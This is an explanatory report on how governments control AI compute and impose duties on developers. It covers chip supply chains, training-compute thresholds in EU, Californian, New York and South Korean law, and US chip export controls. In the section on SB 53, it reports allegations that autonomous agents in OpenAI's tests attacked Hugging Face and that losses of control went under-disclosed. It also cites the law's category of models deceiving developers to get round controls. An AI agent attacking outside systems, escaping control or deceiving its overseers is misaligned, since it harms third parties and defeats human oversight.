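# State Control of AI Compute and the Duties of AI Developers

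## What does state control of AI compute mean, and what duties can follow from it?

Compute means the computing power that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence, as well as the chips and data centres that supply it. A government controls compute when it decides who gets that power, or on what terms. It can buy chips, build its own data centre, forbid chip sales, require licences for them, or inspect data centres. These measures don't act on AI models directly, but developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, need enormous numbers of chips, so a government that controls access to chips can ask developers to accept duties in return.

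OpenAI has disclosed that its compute drew about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. The last figure would power roughly 1.5 million average American homes.

### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the argument its standard form. Its nineteen authors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, note that T. Hwang had pointed to the importance of compute in 2018, in less detail. They start from the three technical inputs to a model: data, algorithms and compute. Once someone has published a dataset or a method, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and the publisher cannot take it back.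 In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. With compute, by contrast, nobody else can use a chip's capacity while it runs one company's job, and whoever has the chip in their building can cut a user off, if necessary by unplugging the chip.

They draw four properties of compute from this, and rate each input to AI and the finished model on all four. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it takes thousands of chips in a building with its own heavy power supply; they cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the size class used for OpenAI's GPT-4 existed in 2023. Owners can shut users out. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. Very few firms make the chips.

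| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These scores are judgements. The last column deserves as much attention as the first because the trained model is what might do harm, and on three of the four counts it scores well below the chips used to train it.

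Newer evidence supports the point about concentration, if anything more strongly. CNAS, a Washington think tank that opposes selling advanced chips to China, reports in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. The memory industry had more than twenty significant producers in the 1990s and now has three main ones: Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. A new chip plant takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, so a buyer whom these firms turn away cannot quickly find another supplier. Ownership of compute has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63 per cent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 per cent at the end of 2025.

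Chips are countable, but anyone other than their owner has to estimate the number. Epoch AI uses company disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending, and it estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that serves as the common unit) at the end of 2025. A government with the power to demand reports could get a more accurate count, but it still would not know what the chips were being used for. As Sastry and colleagues themselves point out, finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it.

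The serious challenge to controlling AI through compute is that developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less of it. *Computing Power* says this makes AI "somewhat less governable" each year, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls it the most widely discussed structural threat to the approach. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If a training job needs 90,000 chips today, the same result in two years would take 10,000 chips at the slow rate, still a large and visible installation, but only 25 at the fast rate. Compute controls are also weakened because developers can improve a finished model by letting it run longer on each question, or by further training that uses a small fraction of the original compute. *Beyond Training*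 (2026) reports a growing view among researchers that counting training compute remains useful as a first screen but cannot support a regulatory system alone.

Yet the leading companies still do not need fewer chips. CNAS finds that demand has grown faster than efficiency, so much so that renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier. The 2024 argument therefore holds up well for the most advanced models at any given time, but badly for any particular ability, which chip controls will eventually fail to restrict. Such controls give a government worried about one specific danger a few years' head start at best.

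### From chip designer to trained model

Epoch AI estimates that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei provide the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power. Nvidia is by far the largest seller. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), put Nvidia's market share at 80 to 95 per cent, though that estimate is now rather old. An Nvidia chip is therefore a fair example.

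Nvidia designs the chip in California and relies on TSMC to make it. TSMC runs foundries, which are plants that manufacture other companies' designs. It prints the circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, then joins the processor to stacks of fast memory. At the manufacturing stage, a government can pay for a plant on its own soil or keep the machines away from a rival, as the United States does with its controls on chipmaking equipment. American law also extends to chips that never enter the country. Under the "foreign direct product" rules, an item that a foreign factory makes with American technology can need an American export licence, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

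The state has the most control over a finished chip when it goes on sale. It can refuse the sale, limit the quantity, or allow it on conditions. Under *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the rules of the US Commerce Department's export licensing agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, officials may check a foreign recipient before they decide, and they can revoke a licence later without notice. The state has less control after delivery. Barnett judges it considerably easier to track new production than to find chips that have already shipped, especially smuggled ones, which leave no paper trail.

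The data centre comes next, and it needs land, permits and a great deal of electricity. A government can grant or withhold these, inspect the site, or own it outright. Location and ownership can also become terms of a deal. When the US government considered letting the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 or more Nvidia chips a year, the main issues in the talks were where the chips would be located, who would run them and what obligations would come with access, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA).

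Most users rent a data center's chips over a network from a cloud provider. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that governments have these providers secure their systems, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce the rules against those who break them. American export law moved some way in this direction in November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that controls on renting chips remotely would come closer to the controls on shipping them.

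At the end of the chain, a developer trains a model and stores it as a file of weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. By Barnett's figures, the weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training such a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running a copy takes only a few, so a state that controls chips has very little control over a stolen or published copy. It has more control over the company that made the model, because serving customers on a large scale takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and running its products for around a billion people.

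Few governments can act at all of these points. According to the older estimates in IAPS, the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, China has 15 per cent and the European Union has 5 per cent. Taiwan has the foundry, and the Netherlands makes the chipmaking machines. Almost every other country only buys or hosts compute. These countries cannot deny chips to anyone, and can attach terms only to what they pay for or allow on their territory.

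### Four kinds of duty, three degrees of force

A government with some hold on compute can ask for quite different things.

- A **safety duty** obliges someone to test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour and to limit the harm it can do.
- A **security duty** is an obligation to protect chips, data centres or weights from theft or diversion.
- Under a **reporting duty**, a company tells the state about its compute, models, customers or incidents.
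- An **access duty** makes it give a model or compute to parties whom the state names, or refuse it to them.

In political speech, "AI safety" can refer to any of these. A well-guarded data centre with a complete list of its customers may still produce a model that nobody has tested.

A state can impose each kind of duty with more or less force. A parliament might require every developer to test whether new models can help with biological weapons, and fine those that do not. A ministry might instead make the same test a condition of using a public supercomputer, so that a developer who declines loses only that benefit. A minister might also request the test, with no formal penalty for refusing.

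In practice, laws, conditions and requests can be hard to tell apart, partly because chips are scarce. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive said demand was about three times what the company could produce. When there is no other supplier, a company that rejects a condition may have to give up the business, so the condition works much like a law. Ignoring a request can also create legal risk. In May 2025 the Commerce Department published guidance listing warning signs and checks that companies "should" make on buyers of advanced chips. The guidance was advisory, but American export law treats awareness of a "high probability" of a violation as knowledge of it, so shipping despite a warning sign helps prove that the seller knew of the violation. Morgan Lewis reports that an exporter received a $140 million penalty in July 2025, the first based on that standard.

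Real measures usually combine several duties. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, sets conditions for certain chip sales to China. The seller must describe the physical security of the receiving site (security) and list intended remote users from China and seven other places (reporting). It must also confirm that no military user will have access, and that customers who rent the chips will not pass model weights trained on them to undisclosed parties without permission (access). An independent American laboratory must test the chip to confirm that it is no more powerful than the seller stated, but none of the conditions requires testing a model.

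### Who holds the chips and who owes the duty

That omission points to the main difficulty, which is that the state controls chips and data centres, but a safety duty has to fall on the developer, often a different company. Only the developer knows how it trained the model and can change it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* states that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The roles can be divided further. According to the law firm Kelley Drye (2025), an American rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, allowed for separate parties to own the data centre, guard it, own the chips, protect the software and use the result.

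Google is the main exception because it designs its own chips, owns them and trains frontier models on them. A condition on its compute therefore applies directly to a frontier developer. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes to Google around a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, about three quarters of it on chips Google designed. Conditions on chips in general mostly apply to compute that other frontier developers don't use. Epoch AI roughly estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million of the about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025.

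Contracts can partly close the gap, as an invented case shows. Alder, an American company, wants to sell 10,000 chips to Birch, which runs a data centre abroad and rents capacity to Cedar, a developer. The Commerce Department grants Alder a licence on the condition that Birch guard the site, report its remote users, and forbid them to pass on weights to undeclared parties. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Issuance of licenses* rule, Alder must send these conditions in writing to the parties they bind and, if the licence requires it, collect a written acknowledgement. Alder writes them into the sale contract. Birch wants to buy more chips next year, so it copies the relevant conditions into its rental contract with Cedar. Cedar gives its name and its owners' names, promises to keep the weights to itself, and starts training.

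Six months later, Cedar has a model that can help an amateur make a pathogen. Cedar has broken no promise, because nobody asked it to test anything.

Suppose the licence had included a fourth condition requiring anyone who trains a large model on these chips to test it for such abilities. Alder can pass the clause to Birch, and Birch to Cedar. But Alder has no contract with Cedar and cannot see its work. Birch can see how much power Cedar draws and for how long, but cannot tell from this whether the tests were any good. If Birch learns of a breach, it can cut Cedar off, but by then Cedar may have copied the weights to machines that Alder never sold. Birch could sue, but it could not switch those machines off. The Commerce Department could revoke Alder's licence, but this would punish the company least involved in the breach.

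Contracts and certifications also protect data centres less than they appear to. Morgan Lewis warns data centres against relying on standard clauses and signed self-certifications, which do not outweigh other signs of a violation. It adds that customers in China may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that American export law applies to them.

A state can use law as well as contracts. American export law already forbids anyone, potentially including Cedar, from using a controlled chip while knowing of a violation connected with it. The November 2026 rule goes further. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the need for a licence can now depend on whom a data centre serves, and that a later change of customers can trigger it even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale. This extends state control far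 down the supply chain, but only over who may use the chips. To make Cedar test its model, a government would do better to put that duty on Cedar by law, and use what it knows about chips to identify which developers are large enough for it to apply.

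## Which duties begin when a model's training passes a compute threshold?

Since 2023, lawmakers who want to put duties directly on AI developers have usually chosen which developers to cover by how much computation they use to train a model. The developer adds up the operations (single additions or multiplications) used in training, and duties begin if the total passes a threshold written in the law. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California, New York and South Korea.

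### Counting the operations

Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter and adds the result, which takes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

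Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Training one with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26, about nineteen times as many.

The smaller model stays under every threshold, but in Europe its developer must still meet the lighter duties that apply to all general-purpose models, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy. The larger model exceeds all four thresholds, although the heaviest duties in California and New York also depend on the developer's revenue, and South Korea applies two further tests.

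The rule of thumb is less useful near the threshold because it covers only the first and longest stage of training. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, also counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. If a developer trained the 500-billion-parameter model on 32 trillion tokens instead of 40, the initial training would use 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the Californian threshold. If reinforcement learning then added 5 per cent, the total would be 1.008 × 10^26 and the model would be covered. For models that use only part of the network for each token, the formula includes only the parameters in use. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time is treated as a 50-billion-parameter model.

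### The American reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first major government measure to use such a count. Section 4.2 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered companies that were training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and total computing power. The order based these requirements on the Defense Production Act,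 a Cold War law on industry and national defence.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department tried to make this reporting quarterly through a proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The rule would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second over connections of at least 300 gigabits per second. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that the reports would have covered plans for the following six months, and that the bureau would then have sent each company follow-up questions. WorldECR's *Commerce proposes new rules to monitor advanced AI capabilities* (2024) lists development work, cybersecurity measures and red-team results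 among the topics the reports would have covered.

The cluster threshold corresponds to about 100,000 H100 chips, each performing roughly 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. At full speed they would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold for reporting a model, in under twelve days, and at a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed in about a month. With both thresholds, officials would have known who could train a reportable model, and they could have compared a developer's own count of training operations with the machines it had.

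The proposed rule would only have required developers to report. A developer whose model did badly in red-team tests would have had to report the results, but the proposal would not have stopped it from releasing the model. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes as part of a generally deregulatory approach. Trump's order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, relies on a classified test of cyber ability instead of a compute threshold.

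### The laws at the end of 2026

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Status in early December 2026 | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Begins 1 January 2027 | $1 million per violation |
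| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 | In force since 22 January 2026, in a grace period | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold and the most demanding duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than expected for its training compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on factors such as its abilities or number of users. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until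 August 2027 to comply.

The Act leaves the practical detail to a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer commits to writing a framework that states in advance how much risk it will accept and how it will measure that risk. For each model, the developer must examine four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. It must normally bring in independent evaluators, and it must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market. It must also send an initial report of any serious incident within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.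 A company that does not sign has the same duties under the Act and must show that it meets them another way.

SB 53 is lighter, and it divides developers into two groups. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a short report when releasing it, on matters such as intended uses and restrictions. The developer must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. It may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report a serious danger.

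Developers have additional duties if they and their affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous year. They must publish a framework for catastrophic risk, meaning a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The framework must describe how the company tests for dangerous abilities, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased weights, and handles the risks of models it runs only internally. The company must also send the state summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, by default every three months.

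Whether this amounts to a safety duty depends mostly on the company. SB 53 sets no test that a model must pass and no maximum level of risk, and the state does not approve releases. The company writes its own framework, and the attorney general can sue it for not following that framework. A vague framework is harder to break than a precise one, so companies have some reason to keep theirs vague. The fines are also small. A fine of one million dollars is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company in the upper group, and developers in the lower group face no civil fine under this part of the law.

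The definition of an incident is also narrow. Stolen weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the state's allegation that in July 2026, during OpenAI's tests, about 700 autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, for two and a half days. Under SB 53, an attack like this that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion is reportable only if the model also deceived its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. The suit, as Xinhua describes it, invokes general law on unfair competition and public nuisance, with penalties of $2,500 per violation. It alleges that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but disclosed 27 to the public.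 *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses the company of withholding "the full universe of incidents". No court has ruled on these allegations, and OpenAI says it has since isolated its tests more strictly.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the Act, at first a different kind of law, now closely tracks California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that it covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so a developer based elsewhere can fall under it. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes two tiers of duties,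 as in California, with the framework required only of large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

The main difference between New York's and California's laws may prove to be who administers them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad powers to make and enforce rules. The department could therefore make the duties more exact without a new statute. In California, a state department will review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

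In South Korea, passing 10^26 operations triggers duties only if the system also uses cutting-edge technology and poses a risk that could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The system's operator may then have to run a risk management plan, protect users throughout the system's life, and report on both to the science ministry, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The minister can inspect companies and order them to correct or suspend a service, a stronger power than California has under SB 53.

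The ministry is not using this power for now. The law firm Shin & Kim reports a grace period of at least one year for investigations, corrective orders and fines, and Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that officials have said they may extend it. The maximum fine is 30 million won, according to Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. A fine of that size would hardly trouble a frontier developer, but an order to suspend a service would.

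### Has federal law overridden the states?

Congress has not overridden state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on 29 November that the main attempts to do so over the past year had come from the executive branch, and that none was a statute. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so an act of Congress could end much of what the state now requires.

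President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to do this. But pressure can change state laws without a court ruling, as it did in Colorado, which replaced its AI law in May after xAI and the Justice Department had sued and before any judge had decided the case.

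Several draft bills in Congress would settle the matter. A House draft in June proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A September draft combined an override of state laws with a federal duty of care and a power to block releases (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, bears most directly on compute thresholds. It would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In November Trahan called instead for a federal minimum that would let more protective state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast expects the question to go in January to a House with a Democratic majority, where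 members are rewriting the bill along those lines.

### Does the count measure danger?

All four laws are based on the assumption that a model's training compute is related to the harm it can do. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls compute thresholds blunt and argues that the state should instead judge how systems perform. There are good technical reasons for this criticism.

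As training becomes more efficient, developers need less compute to produce the same dangerous ability. By the estimates Barnett cites, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take only 10^25 in about two years at the slow rate, or in about seven months at the fast rate. The ability would be just as dangerous, but the model would now be at the edge of the European threshold and far below the other three.

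Distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one, has a similar effect. If the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example learns from the 500-billion-parameter one, it may acquire many of the larger model's abilities, but its own training still takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Letting a finished model run longer on each question also adds nothing to the count, even if its answers improve.

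SB 53 also leaves out specialised models. It covers only models trained on broad data for general use, so it does not apply to a model built solely to design proteins, however much compute went into training. Biden's order had a lower threshold for biological models because a small one might still help to design a pathogen, but SB 53 has no equivalent.

Defenders reply that the threshold only selects which models to examine, and that later tests determine whether those models are dangerous. Compute is practical for this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. SB 53 requires the officials who review its definitions to consider whether developers can know in advance that they are covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria. Outsiders can verify compute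 only roughly, though this would be easier if reporting clusters were mandatory, as under the 2024 proposal.

The reply works well for large, harmless models. Their developers do some paperwork and a few tests, and in Europe or South Korea they can point to further criteria. It works much less well for small, dangerous models, because the filter never selects them for testing. The European Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 is the best answer to this problem in any of these laws, provided officials learn of such a model in time. California only encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models, although SB 53 states that these models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation. By then regulators may have learned from larger models what to test for, but a compute threshold alone would not require developers of smaller models to run those tests.

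## What do American chip export controls require, and of whom?

Export controls apply to the companies that make, ship and host chips, whereas a training threshold applies directly to the developer of a large model. The controls take effect before any model is trained. A company needs a licence to send a controlled chip to a restricted buyer, even if the buyer plans to use it only for weather forecasting. The Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, and a civil penalty can reach twice the value of the deal. For a $100 million shipment, that would be $200 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

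The controls mainly target China, Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo, more than twenty in all. The regulations list most of them as "Country Group D:5" and name Macau separately. This section calls them all "embargoed countries."

### How the rules measure a chip

Officials need a number that tells them whether a chip is powerful enough to control. They use total processing performance, or TPP:

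TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers used

Nvidia rates its H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. On 16-bit numbers the chip runs at half that speed, about 989 trillion operations a second, and 989 × 16 gives almost the same result. A seller therefore gains nothing by quoting the speed at a different precision. If the results differ, the highest is the chip's TPP.

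Since October 2023, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has generally fallen into the most tightly controlled class. Nvidia's A100, which went on sale in 2020, has a TPP of about 5,000, just above the threshold. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000.

### From controls on China to quotas for most of the world

The first controls on AI chips date from October 2022. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), they were meant to hold back China's military modernisation and surveillance without undercutting American leadership in technology. Whether a chip was covered originally depended partly on how fast it exchanged data with other chips, and Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions that were slower only in that respect. The October 2023 update dropped that criterion.

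The same update extended the controls to Chinese companies' sites abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that, since 17 November 2023, a seller has needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an embargoed country, wherever the chips are going. A Shenzhen company therefore could not avoid the licence requirement by building its data centre in Malaysia, though it could still rent one there.

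In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It made advanced chips subject to licensing worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy with few limits. Embargoed countries remained shut out. Every other country got a quota, in most cases 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, which is about 50,000 H100s. (The rule also put a control on the weights of some models, which belongs with the restrictions on models themselves.)

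Small buyers in the middle tier were exempt from the quota. An exception described in *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a notice to exporters, let each end user receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. BIS considered this well below what the most advanced training required.

Large data-centre companies could avoid the quota by applying to become "validated end users", buyers that the government has checked in advance. Unlike chips bought under an ordinary licence, a validated company's chips did not count against the host country's quota, according to questions and answers from the Bureau of Industry and Security. With the "universal" version, one authorisation would let a company build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*. In return, the company had to meet security standards at its sites and accept limits on where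 it put its chips. The text of the regulation, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, required some of these companies to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a new one. A company from an allied country could place no more than 25 per cent of its total AI computing power outside the allied group. A "national" version gave a company its own allocation in one country.

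This rule was the most ambitious American attempt so far to use chip exports to impose security duties on foreign data centres. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed observed that companies in the scheme would effectively submit to American jurisdiction in exchange for the best AI technology. It also reported strong opposition from many American companies. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but the bureau delayed enforcement by 120 days, or by a year for certain security requirements. In May 2025, as the 120 days ran out, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision partly to protests from industry and allied governments.

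The text nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied. The Diffusion Rule had absorbed the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' sites abroad, so exporters asked whether that requirement had lapsed too. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered in May 2026 that it had not, and added that genuine data-centre operators could keep using chips they already had "until further notice".

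### Selling H200s to China

While the worldwide quotas went unused, the government relaxed its policy towards China. The law firm Pillsbury recounts that on 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which pairs the H100's processor with more and faster memory, to Chinese customers in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such licences. They now decide case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within these limits, while AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 TPP, is just within them.

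The security, reporting and access conditions of this rule resemble those in the invented case of Alder and Birch. Several other conditions are meant to give American buyers priority. The seller must certify that the exports will not delay any American order or take foundry capacity from chips meant for American users. Its shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, it could ship up to 200,000 to China and Macau.

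The laboratory that checks the chips must have no financial stake in the deal, and it may test a sample from each batch instead of every chip. The bureau expected about 100 more licence applications a year and estimated the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes per application. Each application has to include shipment figures, chip specifications, security arrangements and a list of remote users. The estimate is hard to believe, but it suggests that the government did not plan to inspect each buyer closely.

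The relaxed policy covers only chips going from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same H200s for its own data centre in a third country, officials still start from a presumption of refusal. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) links to the outlet's report that US records show approvals for more than 879,000 AI chips for China. That number gives an idea of the scale, though it counts chips approved rather than delivered.

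### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Renting was the largest remaining gap. In January 2009 the bureau had issued an opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that could not buy H100s could therefore rent access to them in Tokyo or Kuala Lumpur, and the data centre broke no export rule by providing it.

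The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows this gap. (Readers of the original will find "Super Intelligence" wherever they expect "artificial intelligence", because an executive order has changed the government's vocabulary.) The rule does not declare renting to be an export. It controls the chip, and makes the licence depend on what the chip is for. Anyone who exports a chip, sends it on from one foreign country to another, or changes its user or use within a foreign country has to work through roughly these steps:

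1. Is it a controlled AI chip, or a server or other product containing one? If so, the rule applies even when American parts make up only a small share of a foreign product. Other export rules often exempt such products.
2. Does the supplier know, or think it highly probable, that the chip will go to a data centre that provides compute, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country?
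3. Will that access exceed 12,000,000 TPP in total, at one data centre or across linked ones?
4. Is the work something other than a commercial recommender system, such as the software that picks products for an online shop?

If all four answers are yes, the supplier needs a licence, and officials decide each application case by case. Recommender systems are exempt because the bureau does not think they pose the same threat. According to EconoTimes, companies must meet reporting and due-diligence conditions to use that exemption.

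**What 12,000,000 TPP buys.** Divide 12,000,000 by the H100's 15,832, and the limit falls between 757 and 758 chips. With B200s it falls at about 333. At 16-bit precision and a realistic 40 per cent of full speed, 758 H100s running for a year would perform

758 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (3.16 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 operations

That comes close to the European threshold of 10^25 and is less than a tenth of the 10^26 in the Californian, New York and South Korean laws, which would take more than ten years to reach. Even so, a Chinese company could train the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which needs 6.3 × 10^24 operations, in eight months on rented chips without anyone applying for a licence. Training with 8-bit numbers could be up to twice as fast. The limit is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary buyer in a middle-tier country purchase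 each year, although that exception was never open to Chinese companies.

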